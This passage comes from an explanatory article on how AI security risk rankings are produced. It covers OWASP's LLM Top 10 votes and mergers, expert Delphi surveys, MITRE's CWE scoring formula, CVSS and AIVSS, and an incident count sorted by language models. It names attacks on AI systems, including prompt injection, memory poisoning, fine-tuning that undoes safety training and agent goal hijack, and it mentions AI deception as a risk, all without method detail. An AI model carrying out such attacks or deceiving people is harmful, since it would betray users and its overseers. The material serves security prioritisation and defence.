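| Misinformation | 13 | 9–16 | 7 |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 | 13–20 | No entry |

(In persistent memory poisoning, an attacker plants something in what an AI system remembers between sessions. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect AI assistants to outside tools and data.)

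Misinformation came 13th in the vote but seventh on the list. It rose partly because OWASP gave incident data a quarter of the weight, and partly because the working group left out all six new candidates, including the two that voters had placed fourth and seventh. Lambros and Wilson say only that the group is tracking them.

### Positions in the three editions

The table gives each entry under its latest name.

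| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Widened in 2026 to instructions hidden in images, audio and stored memory |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | None to the name |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Widened in 2025 as agents spread |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | "Supply chain vulnerabilities" in 2023 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | "Training data poisoning" in 2023; absorbed fine-tuning subversion in 2026 |
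| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | "Model denial of service" in 2023; now also covers runaway costs and model cloning |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | "Overreliance" in 2023 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 | New in 2025 as "system prompt leakage"; renamed and widened in 2026 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | New in 2025 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | "Insecure output handling" in 2023; widened in 2026 |
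| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – | Removed in 2025 |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – | Removed in 2025; partly covered by unbounded consumption |

Some entries were renamed only for style. In September 2024, OWASP told its entry leads to avoid words like "insecure" because a name should describe a vulnerability. Other new names changed what an entry covers. The ninth entry changed from overreliance, which is people trusting a model too much, to misinformation, which the model produces, so ninth place refers to a different risk in each list.

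Unbounded consumption is even harder to follow because its definition changed as it moved from fourth in 2023 to tenth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. The 2023 entry was about attackers overwhelming a model until it stopped working. OWASP added unexpected bills in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 entry also covers copying a model by querying it, which overlaps with the old entry for model theft. These positions therefore don't show whether denial of service has become more or less serious since 2023.

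An entry can also fall in rank while its scope grows. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth in 2026, the largest fall of any entry, even though OWASP had expanded it to include new ways a model's output can do harm. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the entries above it became more urgent.

### How a merger can change a rank

Suppose 100 people each cast one vote. The two overlapping candidates about leaked system prompts get 30 votes each, and a third candidate, insecure design, ranks first with 40. If the organisers merge the overlapping pair and add their votes, the merged entry ranks first with 60, even though no voter has changed their mind about the dangers.

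Adding the votes may also be wrong. If the same 30 people voted for both candidates, the merged entry has only 30 supporters and should still lose. The totals alone don't show how many people voted for both. OWASP largely avoided this problem in 2024 by merging the candidates first and then holding another vote.

In 2026 it instead used a rule that gave a broad entry the better of the two vote ranks when the working group merged a narrower risk into it. For example, data and model poisoning absorbed fine-tuning subversion, in which someone adapts a model and undoes its safety training. If voters had ranked poisoning ninth and fine-tuning subversion fifth (invented numbers), the merged entry would count as fifth. A merger can therefore improve an entry's vote rank but never worsen it, which gives broad entries an advantage over narrow ones.

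A ranking also depends on how risks are divided into entries. In July 2024 Krishna Sankar, who edited OWASP's newsletter, suggested that the project cover leaked system prompts within three existing entries. OWASP instead gave them their own entry, which ranked seventh. Under Sankar's proposal they would have had no rank of their own, and another risk would have been on the list in their place.

### How the question changes the order

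OWASP's respondents scored "importance" in 2026. Different voters might take that to mean how often a problem occurs, how severe it is, or how badly developers neglect it. Two other studies from 2026 asked more specific questions, and their results show how much a ranking depends on the question asked.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, many of which have little to do with security. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. If two experts disagree only because one misread a definition, they can resolve the disagreement in the next round, which a single ballot doesn't allow.

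For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between late 2025 and late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, tied for first with competitive dynamics, a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. Both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%. Ranking the two by their chance of catastrophe would put dangerous capabilities first, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

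Those figures assume that organisations carry on as they are. Weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information complete the top five for severity. Saeri and colleagues also asked what would happen if organisations took practical precautions. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. These included environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, which were not in the top five for severity, but did not include competitive dynamics or false information. Some of the difference between the two lists comes from comparing average severity with the chance of catastrophe, and the organisers of a ranking have to choose which measure to use.

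Detailed questions can still be flawed. The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems, although one of the 24 risks concerned their welfare. Several experts said their ratings of that risk reflected uncertainty about the question. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to how the levels are defined could move some risks across the 10% threshold. They asked separately about overall concern, which is probably closer to what OWASP means by importance.

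The choice of raters also affects the ranking. The Delphi panel put false information in its top five, but OWASP's voters ranked misinformation 13th out of 20. The panel was thinking about harm to society, including elections and public trust, while OWASP's voters were thinking about flaws in software, so both rankings could be right.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. The paper ranks defensive projects, so its list can't be compared entry by entry with OWASP's. It ranks them twice, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness.

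| Project | Rank by importance | Rank by cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 1 | Not in the top six |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Permission rules for AI agents | 3 | Not in the top six |
| Risk management framework for agents | 10 | 4 |
| Public hub of security tools and guidance | Not in the top ten | 1 |
| Specifications for top-tier red teaming | Not in the top ten | 2 |

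Four of the six most cost-effective projects are not among the ten most important, which makes sense because a website of good guidance costs much less than a national deterrence strategy. For a company with a fixed budget, a ranking by cost-effectiveness is more useful, but OWASP didn't ask its voters to judge that. A fairly serious risk that takes an afternoon to fix may deserve attention before the worst risk on the list.

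National deterrence ranked first partly because the voters included government officials and heads of AI companies, who can do something about it. A developer building a customer service chatbot, who has no influence over it, would not have ranked it first.

### Anchoring, recency and self-selection

Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that voters may be anchored on last year's list, meaning that they start from the old ranks and don't move far enough from them. The order has changed quite a lot between editions, so anchoring can't be the only influence on it. Eight entries appear in both 2023 and 2025, counting renamed entries as the same, and the Spearman correlation between their two orders is only 0.43. Between 2025 and 2026, the correlation is 0.65 for all ten entries, although the incident data also affected the 2026 order.

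The choice of entries has been much more stable. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that all ten categories from 2025 remained in 2026. Voters ranked two new entries in the top seven, but the working group kept them off the list. That decision did more to keep the list stable than any anchoring by the voters.

Recency has the opposite effect, favouring whatever voters have been reading about. The OWASP newsletter that invited readers to take the 2026 survey also announced a new guide to securing MCP servers, with a warning that a single vulnerability in them could have wide consequences. Some respondents may have read about MCP minutes before they scored MCP tool exploitation. It ranked seventh, which could still be right. OWASP wrote the guide because developers were connecting more and more tools through MCP, and that trend would also worry a well-informed voter.

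OWASP shared the 2024 ballot and the 2026 survey as open links with people who already followed the project. Someone who finds the list useless is unlikely to score 20 candidates for the next one. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, a specialist who had contributed to the earlier list but not to the 2025 edition, agreed that prompt injection belonged in first place but regretted not having tried to "course-correct" the new edition. A single critic isn't much evidence, but his case shows how a vote can miss disagreement when the people who disagree don't take part.

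The vote had only 29 respondents. Adding 30 security staff chosen at random from companies that run LLM applications would roughly double its size and show whether OWASP's followers differ from other security staff.

### Security vendors as sponsors and voters

OWASP announced its sponsorship programme in the same press release as the 2025 list, with eleven security companies as the first sponsors. It explained that the foundation's resources were limited. Scott Clinton, a co-lead, said the money would help the project keep providing "open and neutral resources". Four more companies, including F5 and WitnessAI, joined in 2026.

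Prompt injection was already first in 2023, before the sponsorship programme existed, so sponsorship can't explain its rank. Sponsors' staff may matter more than their money. Security companies supplied some of the contributors from the start, and they also employ the people who run the project. Wilson is now chief AI and product officer at Exabeam. OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* identifies his co-lead for 2026, Kyriakos Lambros, as a director at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. When excessive agency rose to third place, Zenity's chief technology officer said in OWASP's press release that this "tells enterprises where to start".

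None of this proves that anyone voted dishonestly. People who defend agents for a living see many agents fail, and a vote is supposed to collect that experience. But they see less of the problems that nobody pays them to fix, so a vote dominated by vendors is likely to favour risks that existing products address.

Gekker and colleagues had a similar problem and dealt with it more openly. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Red-teaming specifications, which could bring Irregular more business, came second for cost-effectiveness. They disclose all this in the paper. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether the method could have favoured the companies involved. OWASP could allow a similar check by publishing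 the employers of its 29 respondents and separate scores for vendors and non-vendors.

### Why OWASP still relies on votes

In 2023 there was little to base a ranking on except expert votes. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project started, so there were hardly any incidents to count. For the 2025 edition, OWASP tried to collect incident data. Its *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0* (2024) asked for datasets by the end of June 2024, and OWASP promised in its July newsletter to base the new list on them. Wilson later said that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data to influence the decision, so the 2024 call presumably brought in too little.

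Even then, the vote kept three-quarters of the weight. The project's leaders told readers of the 2026 edition that a single noisy year of incidents should not outweigh practitioners' judgement.

They also argue that new threats have no record yet. Wilson made this point in 2024, when malware.news quoted him as saying that the project surveyed experts to hear about emerging risks missing from its data. Lambros and Wilson repeat it for persistent memory poisoning and MCP tool exploitation, which voters ranked high but barely appear in public incident records. They reason that if the list is supposed to warn people, expert opinion should count for more than incidents when a threat is new.

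This is a good reason to hold a vote, but it is inconsistent with OWASP's later decision to keep those two highly ranked newcomers off the list. Invicti reports that the prompt injection entry now covers instructions that persist in a model's memory, and that OWASP leaves systems that act on their own to the separate list for agents. The omission is therefore less serious than it looks, since a team that reads both documents closely will find much of the missing material. But a test plan copied from the ten headings alone would not mention memory poisoning, which the voters ranked fourth.

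## Rankings computed from vulnerability databases

Organisations have been giving CVE numbers to flaws in conventional software since 1999, and there were about 140,000 by August 2020, according to Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. With that many records, people compiling a ranking can calculate the order, and anyone with the same data can check the arithmetic.

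### The OWASP Top 10 for web applications

For *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), OWASP collected test results for more than 2.8 million applications from security companies such as Veracode and Bugcrowd. The companies reported how many applications they had tested and how many had each type of weakness, identified by CWE number. The incidence rate of a weakness is the share of tested applications with at least one instance of it.

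An application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as one with four. Automated scanners list every instance, while human testers tend to record a flaw once, so a raw count would partly depend on whether a scanner or a person did the testing.

OWASP estimated exploitability and impact from about 175,000 CVE records that analysts had matched to CWEs. It averaged the scores for each CWE, but the records used different versions of the scoring system, and impact scores average almost 1.5 points higher in version 3 than in version 2. OWASP weighted the two versions by the number of records scored with each, so a weakness known mainly from old records may look less harmful than it is.

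OWASP doesn't order the list by incidence rate alone. Cryptographic failures came fourth with an average rate of 3.80%, while security misconfiguration came second with 3.00%. OWASP's introduction to the list gives no weights for combining the rates with the other scores, so readers can't reproduce the ranking from it.

OWASP chooses eight of the ten categories from data and the other two from a community survey. It says it includes the survey because turning a newly discovered weakness into a reliable automated test can take years. According to Aram Hovsepyan, an OWASP member quoted in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, 221 security experts took part in the survey, compared with about 29 who scored the LLM candidates.

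Supply chain failures show why OWASP keeps the survey. They had the fewest occurrences in the test data but the highest average exploit and impact scores. Voters overwhelmingly called them a top concern, and they ranked third. OWASP also added a section on trusting AI-generated code too much, though its lead author, Tanya Janca, admitted they had no data to support it.

### MITRE's Top 25

MITRE's CWE Top 25 ranks individual weaknesses and has no survey. The 2025 list used 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025, according to CWE (2025). The formula is

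score = normalised frequency × normalised severity × 100.

Frequency is the number of CVEs with that weakness, and severity is the average score of those CVEs out of 10. To normalise a value, MITRE subtracts the lowest value and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The most common weakness therefore has a normalised frequency of 1, and the rarest has 0.

Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020) tested this formula on the CVEs of 2019 in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script in another visitor's browser, was common and fairly mild. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input such as a search box, was rarer but severe.

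| | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs | 1,571 | 384 |
| Average severity | 5.83 | 8.89 |
| Normalised frequency | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Normalised severity | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| **Score with MITRE's formula** | **48** | **21** |
| Corrected frequency | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Corrected severity | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| **Score with the correction** | **14** | **72** |

(The upper half assumes that severities run from 2 to 10 and that the rarest weakness has no CVEs. The lower half assumes that the weaknesses' average severities run from 5.2 to 9.8, a range worked out from the published scores. The final scores use unrounded figures.)

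Galhardo and colleagues found that the results of MITRE's formula, which seems to treat frequency and severity equally, depend almost entirely on frequency. They made top lists of every length up to 124 weaknesses, once with the formula and once with frequency alone, and the two versions never differed by more than three entries. Only one of the ten most severe weaknesses made the formula's top 20.

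This happens because a few weaknesses have very many CVEs and most have very few, whereas average severities are much closer together. Galhardo and colleagues corrected for this by taking the natural logarithm of the frequency twice. For cross-site scripting, 1,571 becomes 7.36 and then 2.00. For SQL injection, 384 becomes 5.95 and then 1.78. Dividing 1.78 by 2.00 gives the 0.89 in the table. They also rescaled the severities so that the mildest weakness scores 0 and the most severe scores 1. With these changes, SQL injection came first in their list of specific weaknesses, and cross-site scripting dropped out of the top 20.

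The corrected order isn't obviously better. Severity scores aren't proportional to harm, so multiplying them by the number of flaws doesn't give the total harm, which would be a sensible thing to rank by. A flaw that scores 9 could easily do a hundred times as much damage as one that scores 6, but under MITRE's formula it counts as roughly twice as bad at most. The double logarithm gives severity more influence, but the researchers chose it to straighten a curve and had no damage data to fit it to. They concede that there is no ground truth for how to combine frequency and severity.

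MITRE has kept its formula, and both CWE (2022) and the 2025 method describe the same normalisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that cross-site scripting ranked first again in 2025, with SQL injection second.

MITRE changed the data for 2025. It picked out 9,468 records whose CWE looked too vague or possibly wrong, used an LLM to suggest better CWEs, and asked the organisations that had published the records to check them. The organisations responded on 2,459 of the records. MITRE also stopped converting every CWE to its nearest equivalent in a simplified set of 130.

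That conversion had strongly affected the rankings. Improper privilege management had 219 CVEs in 2025, but CWE (2025) calculates that it would have had 633 if CVEs for the more specific weaknesses under it had also been counted, probably enough to keep it in the Top 25. Instead it dropped out, along with improper authentication and the general category for memory buffer errors, which had ranked first in 2019. Much of the change was in the labelling, but a company comparing the 2024 and 2025 lists might think that developers had become better at managing privileges.

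### CVSS and whether its users agree

The severity scores in both lists come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international forum of security teams called FIRST maintains. In version 3.1, an analyst rates a flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how easy it is to attack: whether the attacker can do it over a network (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to help (UI). Three describe the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last, scope, is whether the damage spreads to other components. If it doesn't, the formula is

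score = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. A flaw with no impact on C, I or A scores 0.

A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read, but not change, a company's whole database without logging in scores 7.5, which CVSS rates as high. The exploitability part of the score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. A high loss of confidentiality counts as 0.56, so the impact part is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. It would be the same whether the database held medical records or data of little value. FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and that companies shouldn't use it as a measure of risk.

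The scores also depend on who does the scoring. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for very common weaknesses such as cross-site scripting. When 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most of the 196 users considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

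Random disagreement among analysts affects the Top 25 less than it affects the score of a single flaw, because MITRE averages scores over many records. But if analysts systematically misjudge the scope of cross-site scripting, averaging 1,571 of their scores will not correct the error.

CVSS may also fail to distinguish attacks on LLMs by severity. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) scored 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, with CVSS and three similar systems. The scores varied so little that they could hardly produce a meaningful order. However, the scores came from three language models, whose answers the researchers averaged, rounded and reviewed. Averaging tends to pull scores together, so human experts might have found larger differences.

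### A score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to adapt CVSS to agents. The idea is that a flaw is worse in a system that can act on its own. OWASP published version 0.8 in March 2026, with the formula

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor.

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten characteristics, including autonomy, access to tools, memory that lasts between sessions and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

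Suppose an agent has a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, a factor sum of 6.5, a demonstrated attack and no safeguards. The agent's abilities add 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 5.0, so the flaw scores 7.1 and moves from low to high severity. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, since most of the score comes from what it can do.

The constants are largely a matter of judgement, and OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional. It lowers a score of 10 to 6.7 when safeguards are strong, so no well-protected flaw can rank above medium. OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores or ranking flaws by small differences within a severity band, which limits how finely the system can order a top ten.

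*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) provides some evidence that raters agree. Eight people applied the system to 25 threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, and pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92% of the time. However, that figure doesn't correct for chance agreement, and all 25 threats concerned one protocol, so the agents' characteristics probably varied less than they would across different products.

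Agreement on bands also doesn't determine the order of the risks. OWASP's AIVSS document lists ten core risks for agents in order of severity, as judged by experts, starting with tool misuse. When OWASP surveyed the document's contributors in December 2025, they ranked access control violations first. Near the top, they also placed the last risk on the document's list, goal and instruction manipulation. Its closest equivalent, agent goal hijack, is first on OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The average scores in the survey covered only 31% of the available range, so the contributors may have seen little difference between many of the risks.

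### Forecasts and records of real attacks

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a given CVE in the next 30 days. If EPSS gives 1,000 CVEs a probability of 5% each, about 50 should be attacked in that time, and researchers can check by counting how many were. CVSS scores can't be tested this way because they don't predict anything, and no one has tested any of the AI lists like this.

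The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It lists a flaw only if there is evidence of a real attack, so it is much smaller than the CVE database. MITRE uses the catalogue to produce a separate ranking of weaknesses. This ranking stops at ten because the eleventh weakness had only four CVEs, and a single record could change the order below tenth place (CWE, 2025).

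Scoring systems that measure different things produce different rankings. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several ways of scoring CVEs and found that they agreed on severity categories hardly more often than they would by chance. A company that patches the most severe flaws first may therefore leave open the ones that attackers are most likely to use.

EPSS and CISA's catalogue would be valuable for ranking attacks on machine learning, but both cover only flaws that have a CVE.

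### Flaws with no product and no patch

The maker of a product can usually fix a flaw that has a CVE. Some machine learning flaws are like this, such as a memory error in TensorFlow, a popular library for building models, which gets a CVE like any other bug. Evasion is harder to record as a CVE because it exploits how models learn, and nobody knows how to remove the weakness completely.

Spring and colleagues examined what would happen if such flaws did get CVEs. They started from a public security note warning that attackers can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. No company owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for fixing it. To score the flaw with CVSS, they had to assume a reasonable worst case, such as a self-driving car crashing, which gave the maximum score of 10.0. They suspected that CVSS was unsuitable. The CVE rules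 seemed to favour assigning the flaw a CVE number, but several of the analysts thought it belonged in CWE as a type of weakness.

Under those rules, a flaw that nobody can avoid when using a method gets one CVE for the method, however many products use it. In a ranking based on counts, evasion would then have only one CVE, so it would probably be among the rarest weaknesses and score zero in MITRE's formula. It would also score zero with the correction by Galhardo and colleagues, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Yet evasion is first on both BIML's 2020 list and OWASP's machine learning draft.

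Giving each trained model its own CVE would cause the opposite problem, because the number of records would mostly reflect how many models people had published. Spring and colleagues considered a T-shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer from two well-known image recognition models. Every trained model was open to some such attack, so every published model would have an unfixed CVE. A CVE does occasionally work well, as with the one for a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by improving its machine learning models.

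Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred CVEs a year for models. By January 2026, a database run by the security company Protect AI listed 16,977 unsafe models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the database covers more than one year and many of its entries concern malicious code hidden in a model's files. But they suggest that models could quickly dominate a count if each unsafe model had its own record.

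### What the CVE and CWE programmes do now

An AI working group set up by the CVE programme has drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the playbook covers prompt injection and model files that run harmful code when loaded. The group stressed that most problems are in the applications built around models, which is also where CVEs work best. For example, Microsoft could assign a CVE to EchoLeak and fix it because the flaw was in its own AI assistant.

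In 2020, Spring and colleagues found one CWE entry for attacks on machine learning, covering adversarial examples, and thought at least ten more were needed. CWE has since added more entries for flaws in models, including one for prompt injection, and Cisco reports that a CWE working group on AI now reviews new proposals. But the Top 25 counts CVEs, so a new CWE entry can't rise in the ranking until people publish CVEs that use it.

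Those records are still patchy. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into ordinary flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on models themselves, because it was unclear whether the CVE programme could handle AI flaws properly. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) found 1,359 vulnerabilities in applications built on System One models, a recent type of AI model, by searching security advisories and bug reports on GitHub, but found none in the CVE database. The researchers think there may not have been time for formal disclosure, so some may appear later, but a ranking made from CVEs today would miss them all.

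The number of CVEs for all software is growing fast, with 48,171 in 2025 and about 70,000 forecast for 2026 by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At a forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) discussed how AI tools that find vulnerabilities are adding to the workload. Participants emphasised that more vulnerabilities don't necessarily mean more risk. If the tools are better at finding bugs in code than weaknesses in models, rankings based on counts will favour ordinary bugs even more.

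A specialised database could avoid some of these problems, but the AI Vulnerability Database is far too small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerabilities in it, all from 2022 and 2023. Ten categories would average four vulnerabilities each, about as many as the eleventh-place weakness had when MITRE cut off its ranking of known attacks.

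MITRE also had limited data on hardware weaknesses, so for its 2025 list of the most important ones, it combined expert opinion with CVEs, security advisories, conference talks and research papers (CWE, 2025). OWASP did much the same for LLMs in 2026.

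## How incidents were counted to test the 2026 list for language models

To compare the 2026 vote with real events, OWASP needed to know how often each of the 20 candidates on the ballot had led to an incident. No database contains such a count, so Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the project behind the list, produced one. They collected thousands of records from public databases, used language models to sort them by candidate, and corrected the totals for sorting mistakes.

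The researchers were testing their own list, and one of them also acted as the study's statistical reviewer. But they fixed the categories, the set of records and the statistical model before they looked at any results, so they couldn't keep adjusting the analysis until it matched the vote. They published the results, which matched the vote only weakly. They call the analysis exploratory and separate from the official list.

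### Collecting 7,714 records

Three of the four sources are vulnerability databases: CVE, GitHub's security advisories, and OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities). One flaw can appear in all three, so anyone who combines them has to remove duplicates. The fourth source, AIAAIC, collects harms and controversies involving any kind of AI or automation, such as a hiring tool that discriminates.

Lambros and Wilson searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords, a method that also returns records that mention AI but have little to do with LLMs. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, measured this problem in a smaller collection. They searched GitHub's advisories for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "embeddings", found 295 advisories, and researched every affected software package. Thirty-five of the advisories (12%) were about packages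 with no real connection to LLMs. Another 34 were about packages that people often use with LLMs but that also work without them, such as databases for storing embeddings. Lambros and Wilson used broader terms, including "machine learning", so their search probably returned more irrelevant records.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the 7,714 records collected had enough detail to sort. Of those, 6,297 (about 95%) are security records and 342 are AI-harm records.

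OWASP describes the evidence behind the list as "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", though records from vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws, not attacks.

### Sorting by language models

Three language models read each incident's description and voted to assign it to one of the 20 candidates, or to mark it out of scope if it fitted none of them. Each incident received a single label.

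Language models make mistakes, so one of the two authors prepared an answer key for 1,200 of the records. He labelled each record from its text alone, then looked at the models' votes before settling on a final label. The study also included 323 hand checks of whether records belonged under their assigned labels.

These checks allow two measurements for each entry. Precision is the share of records given a label that fit it. Recall is the share of records fitting a label that were given it. If the models label ten records as prompt injection and eight of them are, precision is 80%. If there were 16 prompt injection records in total, recall is 50%.

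An entry's raw count can be wrong in both directions. It includes records that don't belong (low precision makes it too high) and leaves out records that do (low recall makes it too low). The correction is

true count ≈ labelled count × precision / recall.

Multiplying the raw count by precision leaves only the correctly labelled records, and dividing by recall adds back the records the models missed. The table shows two invented entries with the same raw count and recall, but with the highest and lowest precision figures in the study.

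| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Records with this label | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 93% | 13% |
| Correctly labelled records | 186 | 26 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Estimated true count | 310 | 43 |

A ranking by raw counts would put the two entries level, although A is about seven times as common as B.

Companies use the same kind of correction for other purposes. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026), by engineers at the job site Indeed, calls the share that a model labels as positive the "apparent prevalence" and warns that the true share may be different. An inaccurate model can still give a good estimate, but only if people can measure its errors well enough to correct them. For Lambros and Wilson's corpus, how well they can do so depends on the answer key and the hand checks.

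### From 93% precision to 13%

Precision, the share of records with a given label that belonged there, was 93% for both prompt injection and supply chain problems. It was only 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, so the raw counts for that entry are nearly worthless.

In the formula, halving the precision halves the estimate, while low recall raises it. Lambros and Wilson mistakenly state that low precision leads to an upward correction. An entry with low precision can still end up with more incidents than its raw count, but only if its recall is even lower. For example, 100 records with 40% precision and 20% recall give an estimate of 200. The statement about precision is probably a wording error rather than a fault in the calculation, because elsewhere they describe the correction as removing the inflation from overcrowded categories. The code is public, so readers can check the calculation.

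The precision figures are rough, since 323 checks over 20 entries average only about 16 each. The reported 93% and 13% would match 14 and 2 correct labels out of 15. If entry B's 13% came from 15 checks, its real precision could plausibly be from about 4% to 38%, and the estimate of 43 incidents could be from about 12 to 126.

### What the Bayesian model adds

The simple formula gives one number without showing this uncertainty. Lambros and Wilson therefore used a Bayesian measurement-error model, which treats the labelled counts as unreliable readings of the true rates and estimates which true rates could have produced them.

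The model generated 16,000 sets of plausible values. One set might assume that the models' labels for an entry are fairly precise and its incidents common, while another might assume the opposite. Values that fit the data better appear more often. Ranking the entries within each set gives 16,000 orders, and the middle 90% of an entry's positions is its 90% credible interval. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the true position is in that range. For sensitive information disclosure, the range is first to sixth, which is fairly informative. For persistent memory poisoning, it is sixth to 20th, so the records give little information about its position except that it isn't near the top.

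The model also allows for counts that vary more than they would if the events were independent. This is sensible because a researcher who audits one product may file a dozen security reports in a week.

It can't correct an error it has no information about. If the person who wrote the answer key misunderstood an entry, all 16,000 sets will reflect the misunderstanding, and the interval may be narrow but wrong.

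### Three entries without a usable count

Lambros and Wilson could not measure recall for data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, or unbounded consumption. The evidence for each came from only one of the two groups of records, security or AI harm, so they couldn't check it against the other. They placed all three on the published list by the vote alone, so the incident data did not test their positions there.

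Even a common entry can have this problem. Among 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled with OWASP's 2025 categories, 17 involved unbounded consumption and 18 involved prompt injection. But a collection of social harms is unlikely to include cases of a server running out of memory. Vector and embedding weaknesses appeared in only one advisory, so finding enough examples to measure recall might take thousands of records.

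### One person's answer key

The answer key is the most important part of the study because Lambros and Wilson used it to judge the sorting. One person wrote it. When he labelled the 1,200 records without seeing the models' votes, he disagreed with their consensus on about 900 (75%). In his final labels, he overruled the consensus on 553 (46%).

So he must have switched to the models' label on at least 347 records after seeing it. The three models' labels may have pointed him to details he had missed because he was tired, for example by his eight-hundredth record. He may also have accepted a confident answer when the record was ambiguous. In that case, the answer key partly copies the models' labels, and their measured accuracy is too high.

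Lambros and Wilson attribute the disagreements to ambiguous categories. They may well be right, but a single annotator's labels can't show it. If a second person had labelled the same records and disagreed with him as often as the models did, the categories would probably be the cause, whereas if the two people had mostly agreed, the cause would be the models' errors. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this and call the single-author key the study's central limitation.

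Shifat and colleagues show that two people can apply OWASP's categories fairly consistently. Two of them independently labelled the 100 advisories, following detailed written instructions, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Their job was easier, though, because they had already removed the packages unrelated to LLMs, had ten categories instead of 20, and could give one advisory several labels.

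The key also has few records for some entries. About 38% of its records are out of scope, which leaves roughly 740 for 20 entries, or 37 each on average. The rarer entries must have fewer, so a few debatable labels could change their recall considerably.

The key has a different mix of categories from the whole corpus, so the 46% figure is not the corpus's error rate. Lambros and Wilson published the annotator's blind label, the models' consensus and the final label for all 1,200 records, so a second annotator already has the data needed to start.

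### Records that belong in none of the entries

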